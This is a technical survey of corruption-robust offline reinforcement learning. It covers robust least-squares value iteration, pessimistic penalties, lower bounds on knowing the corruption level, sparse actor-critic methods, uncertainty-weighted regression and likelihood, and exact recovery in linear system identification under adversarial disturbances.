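Value iteration turns a decision problem with H steps into H regressions, so a learner can build a robust version of it from any robust regression method. Zhang and colleagues do this in their offline paper with robust least-squares value iteration (R-LSVI), which assumes a linear MDP and lets the user swap the regression method. The hard part comes after the regression, because the average error on the recorded data can be small even when the error for the action the learner chooses is large.

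### One regression per step

R-LSVI works backwards from the last step:

1. Split the N tuples at random into H parts of N/H tuples each, and set V̂_{H+1} = 0.
2. Start with h = H. For each tuple in part h, compute the label y = r + V̂_{h+1}(s′).
3. Fit y ≈ φ(s, a)ᵀŵ_h with a robust regression method.
4. Set Q̂_h(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀŵ_h − Γ_h(s, a), clipped to lie between 0 and H − h + 1. The penalty Γ_h is optional.
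5. In each state, choose the action with the highest Q̂_h, and let V̂_h(s) be that highest value. Then lower h by one and return to step 2, until h = 1 is done.

A linear fit is appropriate whatever V̂_{h+1} looks like. In a linear MDP, the mean of the label given s and a is φ(s, a)ᵀw_h*, where

w_h* = θ + Σ_{s′} μ(s′) V̂_{h+1}(s′).

A poor estimate at step h + 1 therefore changes the weights that the regression at step h must estimate, but the relationship stays linear.

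A false next state can move the label y by at most H − h, while a false reward can move it by any amount unless rewards are bounded. Even clean labels are noisy, because the next state is random. If rewards have noise of standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the label can reach σ + H/2. A longer horizon can therefore make corrupted labels harder to distinguish from clean ones, even when rewards have no noise.

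### What the random split achieves

Suppose N = 100,000, H = 10 and ε = 0.01. Each part then holds 10,000 tuples, of which 100 are false on average. The standard deviation is about 9, so a part with more than 150 false tuples is very unlikely. An adversary who knew the split in advance could put all 1,000 false tuples into one part and corrupt a fraction Hε = 10% of it. The learner must therefore draw the split after the tampering, in a way that the adversary cannot predict.

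The split also lets R-LSVI learn V̂_{h+1} from parts h + 1 to H and use it to label different tuples, those in part h. If it used the same tuples throughout, a few rewards that were high by chance could raise V̂_{h+1} in some states, and the same tuples would carry this error into the labels at step h. The noise in the labels would then depend on the function that defines them, whereas standard regression bounds require the two to be independent.

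The usual alternative to splitting the data is a covering argument, which proves the regression bound for every value function the algorithm might produce. According to Zhang and colleagues, this adds a factor of √d to the error, while splitting adds a factor that depends on H, because each regression has only N/H tuples. They regard the split mainly as a proof device and say that practical versions can omit it.

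The independence does not fully hold against a strong adversary, who reads the whole dataset before acting and so can make the false tuples in part h + 1 depend on the clean tuples in part h. A covering argument should fix this, but it would reintroduce the √d factor that the split was meant to avoid. That factor would multiply the sampling error, which more data can reduce.

### How the dimension returns

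Zhang and colleagues do not commit to a regression method. They assume an oracle, meaning any method whose output ŵ satisfies two bounds. Leaving out sampling error and constants, these are

‖ŵ − w*‖ ≤ (σ + H)ε/ξ under uniform coverage, and

E_ν[(φᵀ(ŵ − w*))²] ≤ (σ + H)²ε with or without coverage.

The published version of the paper adds that ordinary least squares already satisfies both bounds if all rewards, including false ones, lie between 0 and 1. Robust regression is therefore necessary only when false rewards can be extreme. The first bound is easy to check with bounded rewards. The least-squares error ŵ − w* equals the inverse of the empirical covariance times the average of φ(s, a)(y − φ(s, a)ᵀw*) over the records. The features have length at most 1 and the residual is at most H, so replacing εN records moves this average by at most about 2εH. Multiplying by the inverse covariance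 magnifies that change by a factor of at most about 1/ξ, as long as ε is well below ξ.

In the tabular case, ε/ξ is the effective contamination of the rarest state-action pair. The same ratio controls the error in the weights for linear features in general. If feature vectors have length at most 1, then ξ ≤ 1/d, so ε/ξ is at least dε. With 100 features and ε = 0.001, the error in the weights can reach 0.1 times the noise level even if the data cover all directions equally.

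The bounds for trimmed maximum likelihood do not grow with d, but they assume sub-Gaussian covariates and limit only the root-mean-square error over the data. If the covariates are not sub-Gaussian, the error can grow by a factor of √d, as it does with one-hot features. The error for a single action can exceed the average error by another factor of √d, because a policy can choose actions whose features point in the direction where the weights are most wrong. The resulting guarantee is of order dε for general features, or ε√d (up to logarithmic factors) for sub-Gaussian ones.

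Since value iteration loses at most 2H times its largest one-step error, Zhang and colleagues can turn the bound on the weights into one on the policy. Under uniform coverage and without any penalty, R-LSVI satisfies

SubOpt ≤ Õ( (σ + H)√(H³ poly(d)/(ξ²N)) + (σ + H)H²ε/ξ ),

where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. If σ is at most H, the corruption term is of order H³ε/ξ. With ideal coverage this is H³dε, which matches the Ω(dHε) lower bound in d and ε but not in H.

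One of the surplus factors of H looks avoidable. Multiplying the oracle's bound of (σ + H)ε/ξ by 2H gives only H²ε/ξ. The theorem's third H would be needed if one part of the data could have contamination Hε, and Tran and colleagues use this worst case in their proofs. With a random split and a large dataset, each part's contamination stays near ε. When H = 10, no policy can lose more than 10, so a bound above 10 is uninformative. For 20 equally common pairs, H³ε/ξ falls below 10 only when ε < 0.0005. With H² in place of H³, the limit is 0.005. The preprint calls the remaining loss unimprovable, but the published version limits that claim to Zhang and colleagues' algorithm.

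R-LSVI does not need the values of ε or ξ in this setting, provided that its regression method doesn't either. Least squares with bounded rewards meets this condition, but trimmed maximum likelihood does not. Once ε exceeds ξ, the bound is vacuous because the adversary can replace all the data in the weakest direction.

### A penalty for partial coverage

If some direction is missing from the data, ξ = 0 and only the oracle's second bound remains. It limits the mean squared error over the data to about H²ε when σ is small. For example, in the tabular case with H = 1, the adversary can corrupt every sample of a state-action pair that makes up a share ε of the data. Shifting that pair's reward by 1 adds ε to the mean squared error.

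The penalty must cover the worst case at every pair. A pair with share ν that is off by t contributes νt² to the mean squared error. If the total is at most ε, then t can be as large as √(ε/ν). For linear features, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the corresponding penalty. Without constants and sampling terms, it is

Γ(s, a) = H√ε · √(φ(s, a)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(s, a)).

The full version multiplies this by a factor of up to about √d, because the weights of a linear MDP can have length H√d.

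The learner must compute Λ from corrupted data. Zhang and colleagues take the empirical covariance, add ε and a small sampling term to its diagonal, and multiply the result by 3/5. The ε compensates for clean tuples that the adversary may have deleted. Without it, an adversary could delete all records of a useful action that accounts for 1% of the data, and the penalty on that action would become very large. Adding ε limits the penalty for a one-hot feature to at most about H in the simplified formula.

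An adversary can also make the data appear to cover an action that the clean log lacks. Suppose H = 1 and the clean log contains only action A, with a mean reward of 0.5. The adversary changes 1% of the records to action B with a reward of 1. In the simplified formula, B's entry in Λ is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, so its penalty is √(0.01/0.02), or 0.71, and its adjusted value is 0.29. A's penalty is only 0.1, which leaves it at 0.4, so the learner picks A.

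As long as the penalty is at least as large as the actual error at every state and action, the loss against any comparison policy π̃ is at most

2 Σ_h E_π̃[Γ_h(s, a)].

This sum involves only the states and actions that π̃ visits. Errors elsewhere do no harm, because the penalty prevents the learner from overrating them. In a table, the average of 1/√ν over the pairs that π̃ visits is at most √(dκ). Zhang and colleagues prove the same for linear features, up to a constant, and obtain a corruption term of

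((σ + H)H + H²√d) · √(dκε),

which is of order H²d√(κε) when σ is at most H. If the length of the weights did not grow with d, it would be of order H²√(dκε).

The comparison policy need not be optimal. With enough clean data, the learner does as well as the best policy that the data cover, without knowing in advance which policies are covered. Corruption makes this guarantee much weaker. For H = 10, d = 20 and κ = 1, the bound H²d√(κε) is informative only if ε is below 0.000025, or one tuple in 40,000.

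### Linear and square-root penalties

A penalty proportional to ε instead of √ε already existed. Lykouris and colleagues had used it in 2019 for online learning:

Hε · √(φ(s, a)ᵀΛ⁻²φ(s, a)).

In a table it equals Hε/ν, while the square-root penalty equals H√(ε/ν). For H = 1 and ε = 0.01, ignoring the terms added to the diagonal:

| Share of the data, ν | Linear penalty, ε/ν | Square-root penalty, √(ε/ν) |
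|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 3.2 |

At a share of 0.05, an adversary can move the average reward by up to 0.2, so the linear penalty is just large enough and the square-root penalty is more than twice what is needed. Below a share of 0.01, both penalties exceed the largest possible reward, so the learner avoids the pair with either one. The linear penalty is therefore the better choice for tabular problems.

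With general features, the linear penalty can fail. One-hot features lie along a single axis, but other features can have a small component in a direction that the data barely cover. If the variance in that direction is λ_min, a typical feature vector from the data has a component of about √λ_min there. This component adds about ε/√λ_min to the linear penalty but only √ε to the square-root penalty. For ε = 0.01 and λ_min = 0.0001, these amounts are about 1 and 0.1.

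Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulation with N = 1,000,000, ε = 0.01 and H = 1. They drew three-dimensional features from a truncated Gaussian with variances 1, 1 and λ_min, and repeated the simulation with smaller and smaller values of λ_min. At each value, they averaged both penalties over 1,000 test points and compared them with the largest error that an adversary could cause by changing rewards and next states. With good coverage, the linear penalty was only slightly larger than this error. As coverage worsened, the linear penalty rose steeply, while the largest possible error and the square-root penalty stayed bounded. More data would not have helped, because the upper bound on the linear penalty for a feature vector of fixed length grows in proportion to N.

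The square-root penalty is too large when coverage is good, so neither penalty is tight in every case. A learner could use the smaller of the two at each state and action where both are valid. This would improve the result in the tabular case but would not remove the √ε from the bound for general features. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a better penalty could achieve a rate of ε with partial coverage. Ye and colleagues change the regression itself by giving less weight to uncertain records.

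The square-root penalty may also help online learners. With linear features, the algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues tolerates corruption in a T^(−3/4) fraction of T episodes. Zhang and colleagues say that substituting the square-root penalty would raise this fraction to T^(−1/2). For 10,000 episodes, the number of corrupted episodes tolerated would rise from 10 to 100.

### Why an offline learner must know ε

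The square-root penalty contains ε, so the learner has to know ε or a tight upper bound on it. Zhang and colleagues use a problem with one state, two actions and H = 1 to prove that this requirement is not a defect of their algorithm.

Suppose a log holds 100,000 records. Action A accounts for 95% of them and has an average reward of 0.5. Action B accounts for the other 5,000 and has an average of 0.6. All rewards are 0 or 1. At least two histories could have produced this log:

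- Nobody changed the log. B's mean reward is 0.6, and B is the better action.
- B's mean reward is 0.4, and an adversary with ε = 0.01 changed 1,000 of its 3,000 zeros to ones. A is the better action.

If a learner's loss on clean data goes to zero as N grows, it must choose B from such a log once N is large enough. If the log is corrupted, this choice loses 0.1. In general, if B makes up a share p of the data, its true mean can be ε/(2p) below 0.5 while its apparent mean is ε/(2p) above 0.5, and the loss is ε/(2p).

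The loss is greatest when p = ε. The log then contains 1,000 records of B, all with a reward of 1. Either B always gives a reward of 1, or it always gives 0 and the adversary has rewritten every record. An algorithm that treats the log as clean loses 0.5 in the second case. The theorem states that for any algorithm with vanishing loss on clean data, and any ε up to 1/2, there is a problem on which the algorithm loses at least 0.5 with probability at least 1/4. The bound is only 1/4 because the number of records the adversary needs to change is random and may exceed its budget. If the two histories differed slightly less, the adversary would almost always stay within budget when N is large.

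Knowing ε only partly resolves the dilemma. A learner that knows the log is clean picks B, but one that guards against 1% corruption subtracts 0.2 from B's average of 0.6 and picks A, which is 0.1 worse than B if nobody tampered with the log. The learner must decide how much corruption to guard against before it looks at the data.

The result depends on a demanding requirement for clean data. The learner must compete with "always B" even though B makes up only a fraction p of the log, so κ = 1/p, which is 20 for p = 0.05 and 100 for p = 0.01. A learner that only has to compete with policies whose κ is at most 10 could ignore every action with a share below 10%. An adversary with ε = 0.01 could then move each remaining average by at most 0.1. Such a learner can run without knowing ε, but it needs a limit on κ to be chosen in advance.

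This also explains why R-LSVI doesn't need ε under uniform coverage. The data in the example cover both actions, with ξ = p. The uniform-coverage theorem allows a loss of order ε/ξ, which is 0.2 for p = 0.05, so a loss of 0.1 doesn't contradict it. But a learner cannot have a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the best policy unless it is given ε. If the log is corrupted and p = 0.01, the best policy is "always A", with κ of about 1.01. In this bandit, a learner that is given ε can use the simplified penalty and lose at most on the order of √(κε), or 0.1, while a learner that treats the log as clean loses 0.5.

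The proof also assumes that the learner has only the log. If the learner could check 100 randomly chosen records of B against the original source, the average of the verified values would have a standard error of about 0.05, which is usually small enough to tell a mean of 0.6 from one of 0.4.

An online learner can gather such evidence itself. If it tries each action in half of 10,000 episodes, an adversary who corrupts 1% of the episodes can change 100 of B's 5,000 rewards. This moves B's average by 0.02 instead of 0.2, so if B's true mean is 0.4, its average will be at most 0.42, ignoring chance variation. In larger MDPs, the reset distribution gives natural policy gradient similar access to rarely tried actions, also without knowing ε. Zhang and colleagues report that without such help, the best known online result tolerated corruption in at most about 1/√T of the episodes, though it did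 not require knowing ε.

### Sparse problems with more features than samples

All the bounds so far require N to grow polynomially with d, so they give no useful guarantee for a dataset with 100,000 trajectories and a million features. Tran and colleagues study this case, assuming that only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions. The learner knows s but not which features these are. The adversary may replace an ε-fraction of the trajectories.

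They scale the features differently, allowing each entry to be as large as 1 in absolute value. A feature vector can then have length √d, and ξ no longer has to shrink with d. For example, if the entries are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, ξ = 1 in any dimension. At each step, the rewards and the transitions must also have weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1.

Their algorithms rely on three sparse robust regression oracles, whose sampling errors depend on d only through its logarithm:

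- With uniform coverage, a fast method by Merad and Gaïffas (2022) solves least squares with a limit on the sum of the absolute weights. The sum of the absolute errors in the weights is of order s log d/(ξ√N) + s√ε/ξ, times a factor for noise and weight size.
- Without uniform coverage, an exhaustive method searches for the best (1−ε)N records together with the best s features. It is a sparse form of least trimmed squares, with a small penalty on large weights. Its mean squared prediction error has a corruption term of order σ²ε, but the search is NP-hard.
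- A fast alternative without uniform coverage has a corruption term of order √ε in the mean squared error.

Uniform coverage again makes things simple. Value iteration with the fast oracle and no penalty has a gap of order

H³s log d/(ξ√N) + H³s√ε/ξ.

The bound has no polynomial dependence on d, but it scales with √ε instead of ε, so the sparse method is not always better when data are plentiful. Tran and colleagues list the corruption term of R-LSVI under their scaling as H³√d·ε/ξ. Rescaling the features to length 1, as the theorem for R-LSVI requires, would give H³dε/ξ. They suspect that the factor s√ε is due to a weakness of the regression method and that a better method could achieve √(sε).

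The partial coverage condition requires the data to match the optimal policy only on small sets of features. It restricts the ratio in the definition of κ to vectors with at most 2s nonzero entries. The limit is 2s because the true and estimated weights each have up to s nonzero entries, possibly in different places.

Pessimistic value iteration can penalize too heavily here. The estimation error involves at most 2s features, but which ones is unknown. To be safe at every state and action, the algorithm has to compute the penalty for each set of 2s features and use the largest. The set with the largest penalty can differ from one action to the next, so the average of these largest penalties can far exceed the average penalty for any fixed set.

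Consider a one-step problem with 1,000 equally common actions, one-hot features and s = 5. For any fixed set of ten features, the average of φᵀΣ_ν⁻¹φ restricted to that set is 10. But choosing the set separately for each action allows it to include that action's own feature, and the restricted quantity is then 1,000. After the square root, the factor in the penalty is about 32 instead of 3.2, so it again grows with the full dimension. In Tran and colleagues' example, where the features are independent coin flips, the average of the maximum is only about twice the maximum of the average. These examples show only that the standard proof no longer gives a useful bound, not that every form of value iteration must fail.

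Tran and colleagues avoid the problem with an actor–critic method, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. The actor holds a policy of the same exponential form as in natural policy gradient, with parameters v_h at step h. The critic looks for the lowest value of this policy that is consistent with the data. It chooses weights w_1, …, w_H to

minimize Σ_a π_1(a | s_1) φ(s_1, a)ᵀw_1

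subject to three conditions at each step h. The weights w_h must lie within a set distance of the robust regression estimate, have at most s nonzero entries, and have absolute values that sum to at most H + 1 − h. The actor then adds a multiple of each w_h to v_h, and the process repeats. The final policy is a mixture of all the policies along the way.

The true weights of the current policy satisfy these conditions with high probability, so the minimum is no higher than the policy's true value at the starting state. The critic's estimate is therefore pessimistic there, although it may be too high elsewhere. Pessimism at the starting state is enough because the actor fixes the policy before the critic evaluates it. In value iteration, the learner uses the estimated values to choose its actions, so it tends to pick actions whose values are overestimated and needs a penalty at every state and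 action to prevent this.

The corruption terms compare as follows. The last column sets H = κ = ξ = 1, s = 5 and ε = 0.01 and ignores constants:

| Method | Coverage | Corruption term | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, fast oracle, no penalty | Uniform | H³s√ε/ξ | 0.50 |
| Pessimistic value iteration | Partial | No useful bound when d > N | |
| Actor–critic, exhaustive oracle | Partial | H³√(κsε) | 0.22 |
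| Actor–critic, fast oracle | Partial | H³√(κs)·ε^(1/4) | 0.71 |

With uniform coverage, the actor–critic method has the same corruption term as value iteration. With partial coverage, its sampling error shrinks only like N^(−1/4), so halving it requires 16 times as much data. For the exhaustive oracle with κ = 1, this error is of order H³s^(3/4)/N^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. With s = 5 and H = 2, it falls below the largest possible loss once N exceeds about 32,000. With H = 10, this requires more than 10¹⁰ trajectories, so the setting with more features than samples would need even more features than that. As with R-LSVI, some factors of H come from allowing for contamination of Hε in each part of the data.

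Replacing the exhaustive oracle with the fast one does not make the whole method fast, because the critic must still search for weights with at most s nonzero entries. Tran and colleagues know of no polynomial-time way to do this without further assumptions about the data. If the critic drops the limit on nonzero entries, the factor √(κs) can grow to √(κd).

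## Learning transition models by likelihood from dependent trajectories

Value iteration needs only the expected value of the next state, which a regression can supply. A model-based learner instead estimates the transition function P(s′ | s, a) and then plans in the estimated MDP. According to *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026), model-based offline methods typically fit P by maximizing the log-likelihood of the recorded transitions. Trimmed maximum likelihood, a natural candidate for protecting this fit, drops the least probable records, which may be the most important ones in transition data.

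### Trimming away rare transitions

Suppose a log holds 100,000 records of a machine running at full speed. In 99,500 of them the machine is still running at the next step, and in the other 500 it has broken down permanently. A learner that guards against a corrupted fraction of ε = 1% drops the 1,000 least likely records. A breakdown has a score (negative log-likelihood) of 5.3 and an ordinary step has a score of 0.005, so the learner drops all 500 breakdowns along with 500 ordinary steps. The refitted model gives breakdowns a probability of zero, so every later round drops them again. A better search over subsets wouldn't help, because the 99,000 remaining ordinary steps already have a likelihood of 1 under the refitted model, the highest possible.

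Trimming can even erase outcomes whose probability is much larger than ε. Suppose a log has 5,000 records for each of 20 state-action pairs, and 19 of the pairs each have only one possible next state. If the learner trims 1% of the whole log, all 1,000 trimmed records can come from the twentieth pair, as in the concentration attack, which is enough to erase an outcome with a probability of 20%.

No other rule can reliably tell the 500 breakdowns from corruption. With ε = 1%, at least three histories fit the log:

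- Nobody changed it, and the breakdown probability is 0.5%.
- The machine never breaks down, and an adversary invented all 500 breakdowns.
- The breakdown probability is 1.5%, and an adversary turned 1,000 of 1,500 breakdowns into ordinary steps.

The plain frequency of 0.5% is off by at most one percentage point in these cases. The trimmed estimate of zero is off by 1.5 points in the last case.

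The effect on a planner depends on what a breakdown costs. Suppose the horizon is 200 steps, full speed earns 1 per step, and half speed earns 0.8 with no risk. A broken machine earns nothing. Half speed is then worth 160, and full speed is worth:

| Breakdown probability per step | Value of full speed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 0.5% | 127 |
| 1.5% | 63 |

A planner that uses the trimmed model chooses full speed, which is 33 worse than half speed if the log was clean and 97 worse if the adversary hid breakdowns. A robust MDP planner instead chooses the policy that does best under the worst transition probabilities in some plausible set. If that set contains breakdown probabilities from 0 to 1.5%, it chooses half speed, which loses 40 if the machine never breaks down. The likelihood does not depend on these losses, so it cannot be used to decide which mistake to risk.

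Further assumptions can settle whether the breakdowns are real. If every real transition is known to have a probability of at least 2%, the breakdowns must be false, because an adversary with 1,000 changes could not have reduced 2,000 breakdowns to 500. If instead the adversary is known to be unable to produce impossible transitions, breakdowns must be a real risk.

### Weighting records by uncertainty

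Ye and colleagues (2023) keep every record but give less weight to those with unusual states and actions. The weights do not depend on the reward or the next state, so a rare outcome does not reduce a record's weight.

The reason for these weights is easiest to see with H = 1. Let z_i be the state and action in record i, f* the true value function and f̂ the least-squares fit. The label is f*(z_i) plus noise plus a shift ζ_i that the adversary chooses, and ζ is the sum of all |ζ_i|. The total squared error of f̂ over the data is at most a noise term of order log M, where M is the number of candidate functions, plus

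2 Σ_i (f̂(z_i) − f*(z_i)) ζ_i.

(For an infinite class, M is the number of functions needed to approximate it.) Each summand multiplies the error of the fit at a record by the adversary's shift of its label. If the errors can be as large as 1, the sum can reach 2ζ. Large errors are possible mainly where few records constrain the fit, so Ye and colleagues give record i the weight

ω_i = min(1, α/U_i), where U_i = sup_{f, f′} |f(z_i) − f′(z_i)| / √(λ + Σ_j ω_j (f(z_j) − f′(z_j))²).

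The uncertainty U_i is large if two candidate functions can disagree strongly at z_i while nearly agreeing on the rest of the data. The constant λ keeps the denominator positive. For linear functions, U_i is at most √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), which is the same quantity as in the pessimistic penalty but with a weighted Λ. In this case, 1/U_i² is roughly the effective number of records in the direction of φ.

Since ω_iU_i is at most α, the corruption term in the weighted regression is at most 2αζ√(λ + L), where L is the weighted squared error. Solving for L gives √L at most of order αζ + √(log M). If the learner sets α = √(log M)/ζ, corruption adds no more to this error than noise does.

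The formula is circular because each U_i depends on all the weights. An online learner avoids this by computing each weight from earlier records only. In the offline setting, Ye and colleagues start with all weights at 1, compute the uncertainties, update the weights and repeat until no weight falls by more than a factor of two in a round. The weights can only fall and have a lower limit, so the process must stop.

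In a table with α = 0.02, ignoring λ, a pair with 2,500 records or more keeps its full weight. The weight of a pair with 250 records falls from 1 to 0.32 and then to 0.18, where the loop stops. The exact solution is 0.10, but the proof needs only this kind of approximation.

In a table, all records of a state-action pair have the same weight, so weighting doesn't change their average, but it does change the pessimistic penalty. For a pair with n records, the penalty is roughly the larger of √(log M/n) and ζ/n. If H = 1 and an adversary can shift an ε-fraction of the rewards by 1 each, ζ/n equals ε/ν for a pair with share ν of the data. This linear penalty suits tables better than the square-root penalty of R-LSVI.

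With general features, weighting also changes the fit by giving records in poorly covered directions less influence on the parameters they share with other records.

### The bound, and how ζ relates to ε

For longer horizons, Ye and colleagues run this weighted regression backwards from the last step. They scale rewards so that no trajectory can earn more than 1 in total. With N trajectories,

SubOpt ≤ Õ( H√(log M/(CN)) + ζ/(CN) ).

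Here ζ is the sum of the shifts over all trajectories and steps, and C measures coverage. C is the largest constant such that any two candidate functions that differ by t at some point have a mean squared difference of at least Ct² over the data. For linear functions, C is at least ξ. With the best possible coverage, C is of order 1/d and the corruption term becomes ζd/N. Ye and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this order in general, even if it is given ζ.

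They also give a bound that requires the data to cover only the optimal policy, but its coverage coefficient contains the weights. In the tabular case with H = 1, the weights cancel and the corruption term is at most dκζ/N. For general features, they remove the weights only by assuming that the data cover every feature direction.

To convert a bound in ζ into one in ε, suppose an adversary corrupts a fraction ε of the NH tuples. After scaling, a false reward within the allowed range shifts a label by at most 1/H, and a false next state shifts it by at most 1. So ζ is at most εN for false rewards and εNH for false next states. Multiplying by H to return to rewards between 0 and 1 gives:

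| Corrupted part | Largest ζ | Loss with ideal coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | εN | dHε |
| Next states | εNH | dH²ε |

The first row matches the lower bound of Zhang and colleagues in d, H and ε. Their upper bound, H³dε, holds against a stronger adversary, who may also change states and actions after seeing the whole dataset.

The conversion requires bounded changes. One false reward of a million adds only one to the count of corrupted tuples but makes ζ enormous. The weights don't reduce its effect because they don't depend on rewards, so robust regression handles that case better.

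A bound on ζ may give no useful bound on ε. If a faulty sensor reads every reward 0.001 too high, ε is 1 and no method based on discarding records has a guarantee. But ζ is only 0.001N, so with d = 20 the corruption term is 2% of the largest possible return. Replacing a next state with another of the same estimated value also counts fully towards ε but adds nothing to ζ.

The choice of α depends on ζ. If the learner doesn't know ζ, it can set α to order 1/√N, which keeps the error at the order of the clean-data bound as long as ζ is at most of order √N. With a million trajectories, that limit is about 1,000 full-size changes, ignoring constants.

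Online learners can do better. In tabular problems, Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, achieve a total loss over T episodes of order √T plus the total corruption, without knowing the amount of corruption. Their method that achieves this rate for linear MDPs is computationally inefficient.

### Weighted likelihood

Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, apply the same weights to transition models, assuming for simplicity that the learner knows the rewards. Their offline algorithm has four steps:

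1. Compute the weights ω_i by the same iteration, using the total variation distance between two models' predictions at z_i in place of |f(z_i) − f′(z_i)|.
2. Find the model that maximizes Σ_i ω_i log P(s_i′ | s_i, a_i).
3. Keep every model whose weighted log-likelihood at each step is within β² of the maximum.
4. Choose the policy whose lowest value under any of these models is highest.

Online, the learner assumes the most favourable remaining model instead of the least favourable, so that it explores.

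In the machine example, all the records have the same state and action, so they have the same weight. The fitted breakdown probability stays at 0.5%, and the set of plausible models determines how cautious the planner is.

The proof for regression does not carry over directly. A false label contributes the error of the fit times the size of the shift in least squares, but the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities in a likelihood. That logarithm can be very large if one model assigns the false outcome a very low probability. The 2024 paper therefore assumes that the ratio between the true transition probability and any candidate's is at most B in either direction. This excludes models that give real breakdowns a probability of zero, as well as Gaussian dynamics with unbounded states, because the ratio of two Gaussian densities with different means has no upper limit.

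The paper also measures corruption by ratios. At each visit, the adversary sees the state and action and replaces the next-state distribution P with P̃, under which exactly the same next states must be possible. The cost of the change is

c = sup_{s′} | P̃(s′ | s, a)/P(s′ | s, a) − 1 |,

and the costs at any one step h, summed over trajectories, may not exceed a level ζ_P. (The paper calls this level C.)

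Changing the probability of a rare event can make ζ_P very large. Making a breakdown with probability 0.5% nearly certain adds about 199. Preventing a breakdown adds about as much, because the adversary must act before the outcome is known. Reducing the probability to nearly zero adds only about 1 per visit, but the adversary must do this on 200 visits to prevent one breakdown on average. If it forces 500 breakdowns at one step among 100,000 trajectories, ζ_P is about 99,500, and the bound below guarantees nothing. The same attack adds at most 500 to ζ. A guarantee in terms of ζ_P is therefore useful mainly when the adversary makes small relative changes to the transition probabilities or when no true transition is very rare.

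With a finite class of M models and returns of at most 1, the offline guarantee is

SubOpt ≤ Õ( H log B √(log M/(CN)) + Hζ_P/(CN) ),

where C now measures coverage in total variation. The lower bound is of order ζ_P/(CN), so a factor of H remains open.

The online corruption term sums to HDζ_P over all episodes, where D is the eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest sequence of state-action pairs in which no pair's transitions can be reliably predicted from those of the earlier pairs. In a linear MDP, D is of order d up to logarithmic factors, and Ye and colleagues prove a matching lower bound of order Hdζ_P. Their hard example has d actions at each step, of which one reaches a rewarding state with probability 3/4 and the rest with probability 1/4. Making the best action look like the others uses 2 units of corruption per visit, so the adversary can do this on about ζ_P/2 visits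 at each step. A learner must try each action more often than that to identify the best one, and each wrong choice adds 1/2 to its regret.

Both algorithms search the whole model class, which is impractical for large classes. The 2024 paper suggests estimating uncertainty from the disagreement among several separately trained models, but leaves a practical algorithm to future work.

### Dependence within a trajectory

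By the Markov property, the log-likelihood of a trajectory is the sum of the log-likelihoods of its steps, even though the steps depend on each other. A likelihood method therefore maximizes the same objective as it would if the steps were independent, but the proofs have to account for the dependence because the noise in one step helps determine the covariates of the next.

The two methods of Ye and colleagues largely avoid this problem by fitting each step h separately. Each trajectory contributes one record to the fit for step h, so the clean records in that fit are independent if the trajectories are. In value iteration, the labels still depend on later steps of the same trajectories. A covering argument accounts for this dependence but requires a larger M.

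A learner with one long trajectory cannot separate its data this way, so it matters whether the adversary changes a state during the run or in the finished log. A change during the run corrupts one transition, but the next still follows the dynamics from the changed state. An edit to the log also corrupts the next transition, because the edited state is recorded as its covariate.

### Exact recovery from a single trajectory

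When the adversary pushes the system during the run, dependence can help the learner. Yalcin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Recovery for System Identification With More Corrupt Data Than Clean Data*, study linear dynamics

s_{t+1} = As_t + w_t,

where the disturbance w_t is an attack at some steps and exactly zero at all others. (They also treat systems with control inputs.) They estimate A by minimizing Σ_t ‖s_{t+1} − As_t‖, the sum of the residuals' lengths without squaring them.

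Suppose the state is a single number and the true coefficient is 0.5. The system starts at 0, an attack pushes it to 8, and it decays to 4 and then 2. A second attack of −6 takes it to −5, after which it decays to −2.5 and −1.25. With a scalar state, the estimate is the weighted median of the ratios s_{t+1}/s_t, with weights |s_t|. The clean transitions all have a ratio of 0.5 and a total weight of 19.5, while the attacked ones have a total weight of 2, so the estimate is exactly 0.5. Least squares gives 0.40.

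An attack thus gives the most weight to the clean steps that follow it. In a stable one-dimensional system that starts at 0, this permits exact recovery even if the adversary attacks every second step with values of any size. Each attack leads to a large state, the next transition is clean, and the state shrinks before the next attack. In ordinary regression with independent records, by contrast, recovery is impossible once half the records are false.

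Exact recovery is possible because w_t is assumed to be exactly zero at clean steps. Clean transitions then satisfy s_{t+1} = As_t, and enough of them determine A. With Gaussian noise at every step, an error of order 1/√T would remain after T steps even without an adversary.

Yalcin and colleagues also allow attacks in more than half of all steps. Each step is then open to attack independently with probability p, so the adversary cannot save its attacks for the states where they would do most harm. Attack directions must be symmetric around zero, so their effects tend to cancel. Yalcin and colleagues justify this by arguing that an operator would notice biased attacks. The required trajectory length grows like 1/(1−p)² as p approaches 1. In simulations with five state variables, the estimator recovered A at p = 0.7, while the error of least squares levelled off. At p = 0.001, the estimator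 did not recover A within 500 steps, because a system that rarely leaves zero provides little information about A.

Without symmetry, an adversary can make the estimated coefficient have the wrong sign. *Prevailing against Adversarial Noncentral Disturbances* (Kim and Lavaei, 2024) describes a system with a positive coefficient below 1, where the adversary adds −1 whenever the state is positive and +1 whenever it is negative. Starting from 0.5 with a coefficient of 0.5, the states are 0.5, −0.75, 0.625, −0.6875 and so on. The sign changes at every step, so any reasonable fit gives a negative coefficient.

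This adversary attacks at every step. If p is below 1/2, Kim and Lavaei prove that minimizing the sum of absolute residuals recovers A exactly whatever the attack values, provided the attacks still move the system in all directions. The proof treats each attack as half of a symmetric pair that occurs with probability 2p, then shrinks the other half to zero, which can only help the learner. Recovery takes time of order d/(p(1−2p)²), so raising p from 0.40 to 0.47 makes it take about nine times as long. In their simulations with almost entirely positive attacks, recovery succeeded at p = 0.47 but failed at 0.5.

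### Noise and edited logs

Most MDPs have random transitions, so the condition that clean steps contain no noise is a severe restriction. Kim and Lavaei (2026) prove in *System Identification under Noise and Attack Regimes* that when noise and attacks occur together, no estimator that minimizes a single convex loss is guaranteed to converge to the truth. If the noise is symmetric, the adversary can always find attacks that leave an error, however long the trajectory.

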